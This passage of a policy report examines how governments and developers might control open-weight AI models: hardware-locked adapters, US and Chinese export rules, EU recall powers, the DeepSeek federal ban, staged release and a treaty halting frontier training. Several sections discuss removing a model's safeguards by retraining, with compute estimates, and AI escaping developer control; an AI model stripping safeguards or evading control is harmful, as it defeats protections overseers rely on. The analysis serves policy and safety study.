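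The system was tested on GPT-2 Large and Llama-3.2-1B, which have about 0.8 billion and one billion parameters. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the Llama model scored 95.8 per cent with either the protected adapter or an ordinary one, and 48.7 per cent without an adapter. Requests took about one and a half to two times as long as on an unprotected graphics processor. A rival system that computed on encrypted data took more than 80 minutes per request.

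The scheme requires the adapter's owner to trust that the processor, made by AMD in this test, keeps the operator out and that its signed reports about the software it is running are genuine. If someone found a flaw and extracted the adapter, the copy would work without permission and the owner couldn't erase it. Even if the hardware works as intended, the owner can revoke only the adapter. The main model is an ordinary file, and anyone who has it can keep using it.

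Locking a complete downloadable model this way would require every user to have suitable hardware. Clifford and Saravanan (2024), in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, aim only to make a stolen model inconvenient to run on the wrong machine. Casper and colleagues expect hardware locks and encryption to help with safety only in niche cases. They note that current encryption methods are practical only up to tens of millions of parameters, and that a locked model isn't open-weight in the usual sense because users cannot run it independently.

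### What developers can learn before release

Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining on enough data can undo the safeguards of any open-weight model, so developers can only hope to make removing them burdensome. They consider it unclear whether developers can make removal hard enough to be a meaningful barrier. A safeguard on one model also does little if another developer releases an equally capable model without it.

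A developer cannot correct copies of a model after release, so it has good reason to attack its own safeguards first. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported retraining it for harmful purposes as a test before release. A developer can also begin with limited access and watch for unexpected uses, or keep part of the model on its own servers. Keeping part of the model lets the developer shut it off later, but outsiders may be able to reconstruct the hidden part, especially if it is small.

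## Government controls on published technology, from cryptography to AI

A state can forbid people to use or share code that its author cannot take back. When a laboratory releases Heron's code under Apache 2.0, it gives up its right to sue people who copy the code and follow the terms, but it cannot exempt them from the law. If the laboratory's government later bans the export of such software, a user who sends a copy abroad commits an offence even if they follow the licence.

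In its notes on the open-source definition, the Open Source Initiative allows a licence to warn users about export laws but not to turn those laws into conditions of its own. Someone who breaks an export ban can face prosecution and still hold a valid copyright licence.

Governments can punish only the people they can reach, and in the United States the First Amendment protects much of what people publish. American officials ran into both limits decades ago when they tried to restrict publications about nuclear weapons and encryption.

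### Hydrogen bombs and encryption

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had relied on public sources and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons even if a private person worked it out. In March a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction against publication. In September, while the magazine's appeal was pending, a Madison newspaper printed a letter by another amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, which contained much of the same information. The government dropped *United States v. The Progressive* the next day, so no appeals court ruled on whether the injunction was lawful. The magazine published the article in November.

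Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in June 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. American law classed strong encryption software as a munition, which nobody could export without a licence. The authorities opened a criminal investigation of Zimmermann in 1993 and closed it in January 1996 without charging him. By then people worldwide were using PGP. The export rules did not cover printed books, so PGP's supporters also published the source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to recreate a working program.

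Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method and its source code, but officials told him he needed a licence under the export rules. He sued in 1995. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. United States* that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The court then agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the panel's ruling. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, and a judge dismissed the rest of the lawsuit in 2003. In a similar case in 2000, *Junger v. Daley*, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code but did not decide whether the export rules were valid.

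In all three disputes the government gave way before a court had finally ruled against it. American courts have therefore recognised source code as speech without settling how far the state may control it. The legal status of model weights is even less certain. The Bernstein panel emphasised that programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas, but left open whether the same protection applied to object code, which normally only machines read. A government defending a control on weights would argue that a list of billions of numbers is closer to object code. A developer could reply that researchers study weights to learn how models work, though few people read them as they would read a program.

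A government can also pressure companies that host code. In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service for concealing the source of cryptocurrency payments. GitHub promptly removed the project's code and suspended its developers' accounts. The cryptographer Matthew Green uploaded a copy to GitHub in protest. In September the Treasury explained that the sanctions did not prohibit copying or discussing the code, and GitHub restored it. GitHub had done more than the Treasury required, because a large company has little reason to risk breaking sanctions for one project.

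### The "published" exclusion and the AI Diffusion Rule

American export rules now exempt most published technology. Under section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations, unclassified technology or software counts as "published" once it is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. Papers in public libraries and files on open websites qualify, so the regulations don't apply to them. If a laboratory posted Heron's weights on a public hub under Apache 2.0, anyone could download them from anywhere without an export licence. Weights that the laboratory sent only to approved researchers who had promised not to share them would not count as published.

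The government can narrow this exclusion by changing the regulations, and has done so twice to address particular dangers. Some published encryption software stays controlled until its developer notifies the authorities. Since 2020, files that let a machine produce a gun or its main parts have also stayed controlled when someone posts them online. A similar exception for model weights would override the permissions in Apache 2.0, although developers would probably challenge the exception in court, as Bernstein did.

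The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the US Commerce Department's export controls, first wrote rules for model weights in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It left published weights of any size exempt because the Bureau judged that the benefits of publishing them still outweighed the risks.

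The Bureau also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight model, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal weights when better ones were free. The controls would therefore have narrowed as open models improved. If a company held a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and a competitor then published a more powerful one, the company could have exported its own model's weights without a licence. Closed models made by lightly retraining a published one were also exempt.

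None of this ever restricted anyone in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that an interim final rule released on 16 November 2026 rescinds the regulations, which the Bureau acknowledged had "never been enforced". The rescission takes effect when the Federal Register publishes it. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, dates the rescission to May 2025, when the Bureau had only announced it.

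The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that will give companies based in China, Russia and about twenty other places more computing power than roughly 750 Nvidia H100s. This makes it harder to train a large model or serve it to millions of people, but doesn't affect someone running gpt-oss-120b on one graphics processor.

Without the Diffusion Rule, the United States has no general licensing threshold for model weights, but it can still act against individual closed models. In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users.

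### China's Announcement No. 48

China has gone further towards controlling weights. On 16 October 2026 its Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies whose export China prohibits or restricts. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48, invited comments until 15 November. It also required companies, with immediate effect, to register any export of the listed technologies, including exports already under way, until the revised catalogue takes effect.

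In *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns companies to distinguish the proposed bans and licence requirements from the duty to register, which is already law. Six of the AI technologies would fall under a ban and seventeen would need a licence.

The proposed bans cover tools that generate malicious code and alter it to avoid detection, if they meet set thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They also cover models that a company trains on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese law, and offers as a service. Models trained on the less sensitive "important data" would need a licence unless the data was already lawfully public, or it made up no more than 0.1 per cent of the total and the developer met several other conditions.

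The licensing proposal with the widest effect covers the "core technology" of the largest and best models, including the weights, important checkpoints saved during training, source code, the architecture, and methods for faster training and use. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) sets out three thresholds, of which a model has to meet only one. The table lists these alongside ChinaTalk's assessment of which Chinese models met them in October 2026, based mainly on Epoch AI's estimates.

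| Measure | Draft threshold | Chinese models that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | At least 10^26 operations | None; the largest used about 2 × 10^25 |
| Size | At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
| Ranking at the time of export | In the global top ten for certain capabilities | Depends on which rankings officials accept |

A developer could avoid the size threshold by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, as ChinaTalk points out. The ranking threshold would be harder to plan for, because the draft mentions overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide use, safety and training efficiency but doesn't name an organisation whose rankings count. A fairly weak model might need a licence just because many people use it.

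Whether an activity counts as an export depends on what the foreign user receives. Suppose a Chinese laboratory has a model with three trillion parameters. According to the ministry's answers in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), the laboratory could let foreigners use it through an app or a programming interface without an export licence, because the technology would stay in China. Putting a lightweight version on users' devices would also be outside the controls. Giving a company in Brazil the full weights would require a licence, and JT&N add that this holds even if the laboratory keeps all the intellectual property. Running the model on the laboratory's own cloud servers abroad would still be an export, but could qualify for an automatic licence.

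The ministry proposes automatic licensing for open-sourcing too, which it describes as amounting to export on declaration. The laboratory would report that it was about to publish the weights and could then do so almost immediately. The controls would no longer apply to a technology once an open-source release or academic paper had made it public. Kimi K3 exceeds the size threshold, but its weights are already public, so people could keep copying them across borders under the new catalogue.

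The draft puts the control just before publication, the last point at which a government can stop every copy. An automatic licence hardly restricts a release, but officials learn from it what a laboratory is about to publish. If they later decided that models were becoming too dangerous, they could stop granting licences automatically, which would block the next model but leave earlier ones in circulation.

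Akin read the automatic licences as available only for technologies on the restricted list, while the exclusion for public technology covers every AI entry, including the banned ones. If so, a company could not use an automatic licence to publish a banned hacking tool for the first time, but the ban would no longer cover a tool that was already public. ChinaTalk notes that laboratories also have a reason to publish large models before the catalogue becomes final. The exclusion would apply only to what they had published, so a laboratory that released its weights but kept its training code private would still need a licence to send that code to a partner abroad.

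Registration is awkward for an open release because exporters have to give details of the recipient, the destination and the intended use, and a model on a public hub has no particular recipient. An American author trying to terminate a permissive licence under section 203 faces much the same difficulty. The registration form has a space for exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that required registration while officials were still consulting, and concludes that the Chinese government wants better information before it decides what to license.

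### What Chinese laboratories did next

At least two laboratories registered within a week. ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and then open-sourced models and licensed them abroad. Its source was Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account belonging to China's state broadcaster, which had an interest in showing that the system worked smoothly. MiniMax confirmed its registration to the Hong Kong stock exchange. According to Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026), the registration covered some models it had not yet released. These cases show that laboratories treat an open release as something they must register, but not how officials would respond to a model that worried them.

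In November, Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg that Alibaba had released the latest version of its main Qwen model without the weights, so nobody could download the full version. Bloomberg linked this to the government's proposal but gave no explanation from Alibaba. The company had already kept some of its largest Qwen models closed in 2025, well before the announcement, and it earns more when customers have to use its cloud. The proposal may have influenced the decision, but the timing is weak evidence that it did.

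Other developers changed their models before release. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of Hy4, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.AI carried out security reviews and warned affected organisations about vulnerabilities before it published GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the announcement, so at least some of this caution was not a response to it. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing material on attacks from the training data was a good compromise between cost and effectiveness, but that no method could eliminate the risk.

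No final catalogue seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Two days after the consultation closed, *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), in the state-run newspaper Global Times, still referred to the measures as proposed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), published on 3 December, did the same, though the law firm may have written it before the consultation closed. The thresholds and exemptions could therefore still change.

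### The European Union's power to recall a model

China's proposal deals with unreleased models, while the European Union's AI Act also provides for the recall of models already in use. Under Article 93, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it, where "necessary and appropriate". General-purpose models, such as large language models, can perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission's AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first.

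Although this is called a request, a provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained these enforcement powers in August 2026 and does not seem to have used them to remove a model yet.

Article 3 of the Act defines withdrawal as any measure that aims to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. It defines recall as any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use, after the provider has made it available to deployers. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

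These definitions do not fit downloaded weights well. They refer to AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot, whereas Article 93 refers to models. The Commission would presumably give the words the same meaning for both, but a provider could dispute that. The definition of recall also leaves out people who run a model at home as a hobby, because they are not deployers. Both definitions depend on what a measure aims to do, so a provider could carry out a recall in the legal sense without getting back every copy.

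If the Commission asked OpenAI to recall gpt-oss-120b from the European market, OpenAI could delete its own download page and ask Hugging Face, Nvidia and other hosts to remove theirs. It could also publish a notice asking European businesses to stop using the model, and write to those it knew about. But it could not disable the copies on their machines, and the Apache licence would prevent it from suing a business that refused to stop.

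The Commission would have good grounds to fine OpenAI if the company left its own page online. A fine for failing to destroy copies that nobody could find would be much harder to justify, since EU law requires penalties to be proportionate. In practice, recalling an open-weight model would probably mean withdrawing it from the main hosts and telling known business users to stop using it.

Article 93 is addressed to the provider, so a recall request would not directly oblige a volunteer hosting a mirror to act. National authorities have separate powers over finished AI systems, and could order a company to correct a risky chatbot built on the recalled model or take it off the market, whatever the licence permitted. They would first need to know which model the chatbot used.

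The Act gives open-source developers some relief, including an exemption from certain documentation duties, unless their model poses a "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. ChinaTalk cites estimates that put the most heavily trained Chinese models at about twice that level. A laboratory could therefore publish a model well below China's computing threshold and still face the Act's strictest duties in Europe.

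### Removing DeepSeek from federal computers

The United States has come much closer to a recall by giving orders to users. On 24 July 2026 the Secretary of Homeland Security, Markwayne Mullin, directed federal civilian agencies to stop acquiring DeepSeek's products and to remove those they already had. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that agencies had to comply immediately unless they obtained an exception. The order does not cover national security systems. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates Mullin's letter to 26 June, but ExecutiveGov gives July, as does the law firm Wiley in Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026).

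The order became public only in October, shortly before the Federal Register printed it on the 20th. Agencies had 60 days from July to ask for an exception, so that deadline had already passed, though they presumably received the order directly. The Secretary must review the order every year.

Most of DeepSeek's models carry the MIT licence or similarly open terms, but that gave the agencies no protection, because the authorities above an organisation can forbid it to run a program even when the licence allows it.

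Mullin's main concern was that data federal employees typed into DeepSeek would end up on servers in China, where the government could demand it. This is a good reason to block DeepSeek's app and website, but a weaker one to remove downloaded weights, because a model running on an agency's own computer doesn't need to send anything to China. But according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026), the order specifically identifies the company's free open-source models as a danger. The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence issued their own orders without giving reasons.

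The civilian order is broader than the other two because it also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Government contractors must make reasonable inquiries, including about their subcontractors, and report anything they find within three business days. They may not use such products on civilian contracts in future.

Compliance will be difficult for a contractor several steps removed from DeepSeek. Its supplier may have retrained a model that somebody else built from DeepSeek's, and Jewitt and colleagues found that most models on Hugging Face don't name a parent. A contractor may make a reasonable inquiry, get an honest but mistaken answer from its suppliers, and still have DeepSeek's weights on its servers. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, also sees tracking DeepSeek in third-party products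 as a major challenge, and notes that the ban does not affect personal use on private computers.

China's commerce ministry protested that the order harmed Chinese companies and disregarded an understanding between the two countries' leaders, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus*. DeepSeek did not have to withdraw its models, which stayed on Hugging Face, and an American company with no federal contracts could go on using them.

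### How far each control reaches

The table compares the controls by whom and what they can affect.

| Control | Future releases | Hosts | Users | Existing copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Progressive* injunction | Blocked one article for six months | No effect on other publishers | No effect | None to recall |
| US encryption rules before 2000 | Licence needed to export or post code online | At risk if foreigners could download the code | Free to use encryption at home | Copies abroad kept spreading |
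| AI Diffusion Rule, never enforced | Closed weights only | Published weights exempt | Published weights exempt | Published weights exempt |
| Announcement No. 48, as drafted | Licence needed, automatic for open-sourcing | Public models excluded | Public models excluded | Excluded once public |
| Article 93 of the EU AI Act | Commission can restrict a model's availability | Through the provider's requests | Businesses, through the provider | Depends on whether their holders cooperate |
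| US order on DeepSeek | No effect | No effect | Civilian agencies and their contractors | Agencies must remove theirs |

The DeepSeek order can be enforced against copies of the model because the government already controls the computers it covers. The government can search them, discipline employees who disobey and cancel a contractor's work. The European Commission has much less control over a company in Lyon that downloaded the same weights, and China's ministry has none over a university in Brazil. None of these measures lets officials search a private person's hard drive for a model.

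Governments could go further by making it a crime to possess certain weights, as most already do with images of child sexual abuse, but such bans on general-purpose models are only proposals so far. A ban would make law-abiding companies delete their copies, whatever their licences allowed. Police would still have to find the remaining copies, and a model file on an encrypted drive looks like any other encrypted data.

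## Proposals for controlling distribution when frontier development is restricted

Officials who want to control a model after its release have to find copies that people keep on private drives. Most current proposals therefore act earlier. Some would delay or block the release, others would pressure the companies that host models, and the most ambitious would limit the computing power and research that go into new models. Supporters of these proposals disagree sharply about how dangerous open weights are, but none of them claim that anyone can withdraw a released model.

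### Stopping a release in court

In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was showing members of Congress a draft bill on frontier AI. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of disaster. The disaster would have to involve over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Registered outside evaluators would review each developer regularly and report any such risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Only that department could act on the report, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

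*Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, in The National Law Review, reports that the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic's newest models in June with a letter it never published. Requiring a judge would make this harder to repeat. Anthropic has an obvious interest in preventing a repeat.

The bill is based on a policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June. The framework covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. In extreme cases, the government could restrict access to models already in use. Anthropic suggests several protections against abuse of this power, such as requiring the agency to go to court and to treat equally capable models alike.

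Critics object that the bill's damage thresholds are high and that Anthropic drafted a law that would regulate its own business, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would also let the government halt dangerous deployments. The bill's strength matters because it would override some state laws, and Anthropic argued in June that Congress should do this only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in the company's framework. Anthropic says the bill does represent the framework's proposals, which a spokesperson called "sensible policies", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*.

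The test of imminent risk works better for closed models than for open ones. If a closed model looks worrying but not yet dangerous, a judge can wait for more evidence and still suspend it later. With an open-weight model, a judge would have to act before publication, when any harm may be months away and depend on how others use the weights. The June framework also proposes regular outside reviews but doesn't make each release wait for one, so a developer might publish weights between reviews. A laboratory below both the revenue and the spending thresholds would be exempt from the rules, even if it published a model that anyone could copy.

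### Releasing weights in stages

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has proposed tiered release, a middle course between publishing weights to everyone and keeping them on the developer's servers. A detailed plan of this kind comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, sort models into three zones:

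| Zone | Condition | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk stays acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards | Publishes the weights |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with precautions by the developer and the hosts | Releases in stages, or gives access only to vetted users or through its own servers |
| Red | The model crosses a set limit, for example on biological or cyber threats | Suspends the release |

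A developer has to judge an open-weight model by the most harm a skilled team could cause with it after retraining, because one such team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for people who could not have done so themselves. Tse and colleagues therefore want an open model to count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. That level also depends on how well society could cope at the time, for example on whether companies that make DNA to order screen their orders.

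Z.AI took this approach with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access and offered the model through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

A staged release fails if the weights leak from the first group, as LLaMA's did within a week of Meta offering the model to approved researchers. A developer can reduce that risk by keeping the weights on its own servers until the last stage. If the weights are eventually released, the benefit of the delay depends on what other people do in the meantime. Software companies can use a few weeks to fix the flaws a model finds, but the same delay would help much less against a biological threat, because new vaccines and screening systems take far longer to prepare.

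Tse and colleagues also recommend comparing each model with what people can already get, so that a model well behind the closed frontier needs only light checks. This avoids pointless restrictions, but each release then becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. They acknowledge that small increases in risk can add up even if each release looks acceptable by itself, and ask developers to review the overall trend periodically. They don't set a numerical limit on the total increase. Their plan also excludes the risk of humans losing control of AI, because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases it.

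### Pressure on hosts and cloud companies

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. The US government had no direct way to stop a company in Beijing from doing so, but it had power over the American companies that might host the model, sell it or do business with Moonshot.

Officials had been looking at such measures since 2025, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. They could put Chinese laboratories on a sanctions list or issue security warnings. An executive order could also impose security requirements and legal liability on American companies that hosted Chinese models. After Kimi K3 appeared, the White House chief of staff and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries also discussed a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies dealing with the developers, according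 to New York Times reporting cited in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

A blacklist would mainly have limited what American companies could sell to Moonshot, and it would not have affected weights already online. The cloud ban might have deprived Chinese developers of some rented chips, but Moonshot already had an agreement with Alibaba to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Liability for hosts would probably have affected American businesses most, because many of them rent access to models instead of running their own. Anyone with suitable hardware could still have downloaded the weights from a host abroad.

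The threat of liability could deter companies from using a model without a formal ban. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that the government would create just enough legal risk to make regulated companies avoid Chinese models. If it frightened the big cloud companies too, he thought, start-ups would move to "sketchier providers". GitHub went further than sanctions required when it removed the Tornado Cash code in 2022, which suggests that large companies can be as cautious as he expects.

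The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned that this could become regulatory capture, in which established companies use safety rules to keep competitors out. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting a ban on open-weight models. He argued that open weights from any country can carry more risk because developers can hardly monitor them and "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn" (quoted in eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests*). He asked for safety tests and tighter controls on exporting advanced chips to China.

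Some official complaints were about how Moonshot made Kimi K3 rather than what people might do with it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable model and illegally acquiring Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Supporters of open models told Axios that if the government treated distillation as theft, it might end up restricting models that other developers built independently.

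Twenty-five companies and organisations published an open letter on 24 July defending open weights. The administration soon turned from restricting Chinese models to making American ones more competitive. On 4 August it told American laboratories that open-weight models would be exempt from its voluntary safety testing, as The Straits Times reports. The testing therefore covered only models that their developers could still withdraw after a bad result.

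The retreat didn't extend to the government's own computers. The order to remove DeepSeek from civilian agencies has the same date as the industry letter. A source close to the government had told Axios in July to expect something "slower and more durable" than a ban, including procurement rules, and the DeepSeek order fits that description.

### The case for leaving weights open

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated 24 July, begins with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, who challenged the belief that software would advance only if companies kept their code private. It credits them with software that now supports most of the internet and is used by the US military. The signatories expect open weights to spread the benefits of AI in the same way. They want the government to deal with unlawful copying from closed models through "targeted legal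 and commercial frameworks" rather than broad restrictions on training techniques.

According to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, Microsoft organised the letter, and 235 companies, including OpenAI, had signed it by 2 August. Many of them would gain from the policy. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out machines to run them on. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, described the dispute as a "cage fight" that was mostly about money and market power.

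The comparison with open-source software is only partly convincing, because programmers can read open code, find a flaw and publish a correction, but nobody can read a model's weights in that way. The signatories make a stronger argument that closed models can also fail, and that outsiders may not notice. Researchers need the weights for some safety research. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". These arguments don't rule out delaying the release of the most capable models by a few weeks, because researchers would still get the weights.

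The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, has suggested releasing models on a schedule. A date known in advance would give defenders time to prepare, but each release would still be permanent. The Atlantic Council, another think tank, has argued for regulating what people do with models. A law against hacking applies whichever copy of a model the hacker used, so police don't have to trace the file. This works well for crimes that the threat of prison can deter and a court can punish afterwards. It offers much less protection against someone who intends to release a pathogen and doesn't expect to face trial.

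The US government's earlier advice also favoured openness. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, recommended against restricting open weights at that time. It found that the evidence was not strong enough to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence on what open models added to the risks from other technology, and to be ready to act if those risks grew. The NTIA's method still makes sense, but its conclusion was about much weaker models. Open developers had then only just matched GPT-4, more than a year after its release, whereas by 2026 they were about four months behind on average.

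### What the MIRI agreement would do about published work

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, believes that AI much more capable than people at all mental tasks would probably cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty, to be led by the United States and China, that would stop the development of such AI, possibly for decades. They concede that the political will does not yet exist, and propose starting with smaller steps such as sharing information.

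| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| New training run up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| New training run between 10^22 and 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it; only listed methods allowed |
| New training run above 10^24 | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 | Prohibited |
| More than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, in one cluster | Only in a monitored facility |

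These limits are low. By their estimates, gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10^24 operations to train and DeepSeek-R1 about 4 × 10^24, so the treaty would prohibit anyone from training either model again.

Article VIII restricts research that would greatly increase the abilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically reduce the computing needed to train it. It also restricts research on designing and making better AI chips, and on methods of training across scattered computers that would allow dangerous development outside monitored facilities. An international body would decide which of this work to monitor and which to prohibit. Governments would have to prevent prohibited research and could not assist or share it, including by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. Research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis would remain unrestricted.

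The article has no procedure for withdrawing papers or code that are already public. Scher and colleagues say only that restricting research is a challenge when the relevant knowledge "is already distributed in the private sector". Most of the restricted categories are for improvements and new designs, which suggests that the drafters had future work in mind. The category on scattered training, however, covers "methods" without requiring them to be new. If the international body prohibited a method described in a 2024 paper, governments might have to stop websites from hosting the paper, but the draft doesn't specify whether they would.

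A separate rule would limit the use of known methods. Anyone planning a training run above 10^22 operations would have to submit the code and data, and could use only techniques on an approved list. A researcher could read about an unapproved method and try it on a small model, but could not lawfully use it in a run above that threshold.

According to the draft's notes, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 operations as of mid-2025. Because developers have openly released many of these, Scher and colleagues write that "it is not feasible to prevent people from using them". They think governments can still prevent large modifications, which is the purpose of the 10^23 limit on further training.

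That limit would not protect a model's safeguards. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, so the longest attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their filtered models, with 300 million tokens and 6.9 billion parameters, took about 1.2 × 10^19 operations. This is one eight-hundredth of the level at which a developer would even have to report a run, and the same attack on a model a hundred times larger would still be below that level.

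The research ban is the hardest part to defend. In the United States it would raise the free-speech question that the government avoided by dropping its case against *The Progressive*. Scher and colleagues describe that precedent as constitutionally unresolved. They also accept that governments could abuse the powers to monitor computers and track researchers, but reply that without an agreement a handful of people might control a superintelligent system, which would be a far greater concentration of power. People who think such a system is unlikely, or that developers could make it safe, have little reason to accept that risk of abuse.

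### A training ban with the software left alone

Suppose most countries adopt the 10^24 limit next year, but PyTorch, published papers and existing weights stay available. A hospital that uses an open model to summarise patients' notes can keep doing so. It can also retrain the model on its own records, because that takes far less computing than the limit allows.

The frontier laboratories also keep their software, because PyTorch's BSD licence is still valid. They can continue selling access to models they have already trained. But inspectors now watch their data centres, so they have to stop the training runs that would have produced the next generation of models.

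A start-up with 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, doesn't need to have its hardware inspected. It has the published recipe for DeepSeek-R1 and the same software as everyone else. It can adapt existing models or build small ones, but it can't realistically train a large model from scratch. OpenAI used 2.1 million chip-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, which would take 16 chips about 15 years.

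A company or government that decides to violate restrictions on frontier development already has the code and the papers, and it can use existing open models to produce training data. It lacks only computing capacity, which requires thousands of chips, a building to house them and enough electricity to run them. Taking PyTorch off the internet would not slow it down, because it would have kept a copy. The removal would mainly cut off students and small companies.

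Proposals to stop frontier development concentrate on computing power. MIRI's *Summary* explains that software is much harder to monitor, whereas AI chips pass through a few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that TSMC needs to produce the most advanced chips. A chip is also a physical object that only one project can use at a time. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with the equivalent of about 10,000 H100 chips, but expect the search to become quite difficult below 100 chips.

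The draft's definition of frontier training methods excludes prompting and other techniques that leave the weights unchanged, so it would not cover people who make a released model more useful by giving it better instructions and tools. Scher and colleagues did not think that the models of August 2025 could do much to bring superintelligence closer. But they warned that if a model could already cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Such controls could work in a monitored data centre, but not on a privately owned computer with a downloaded model.

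### How a limit on computing power erodes

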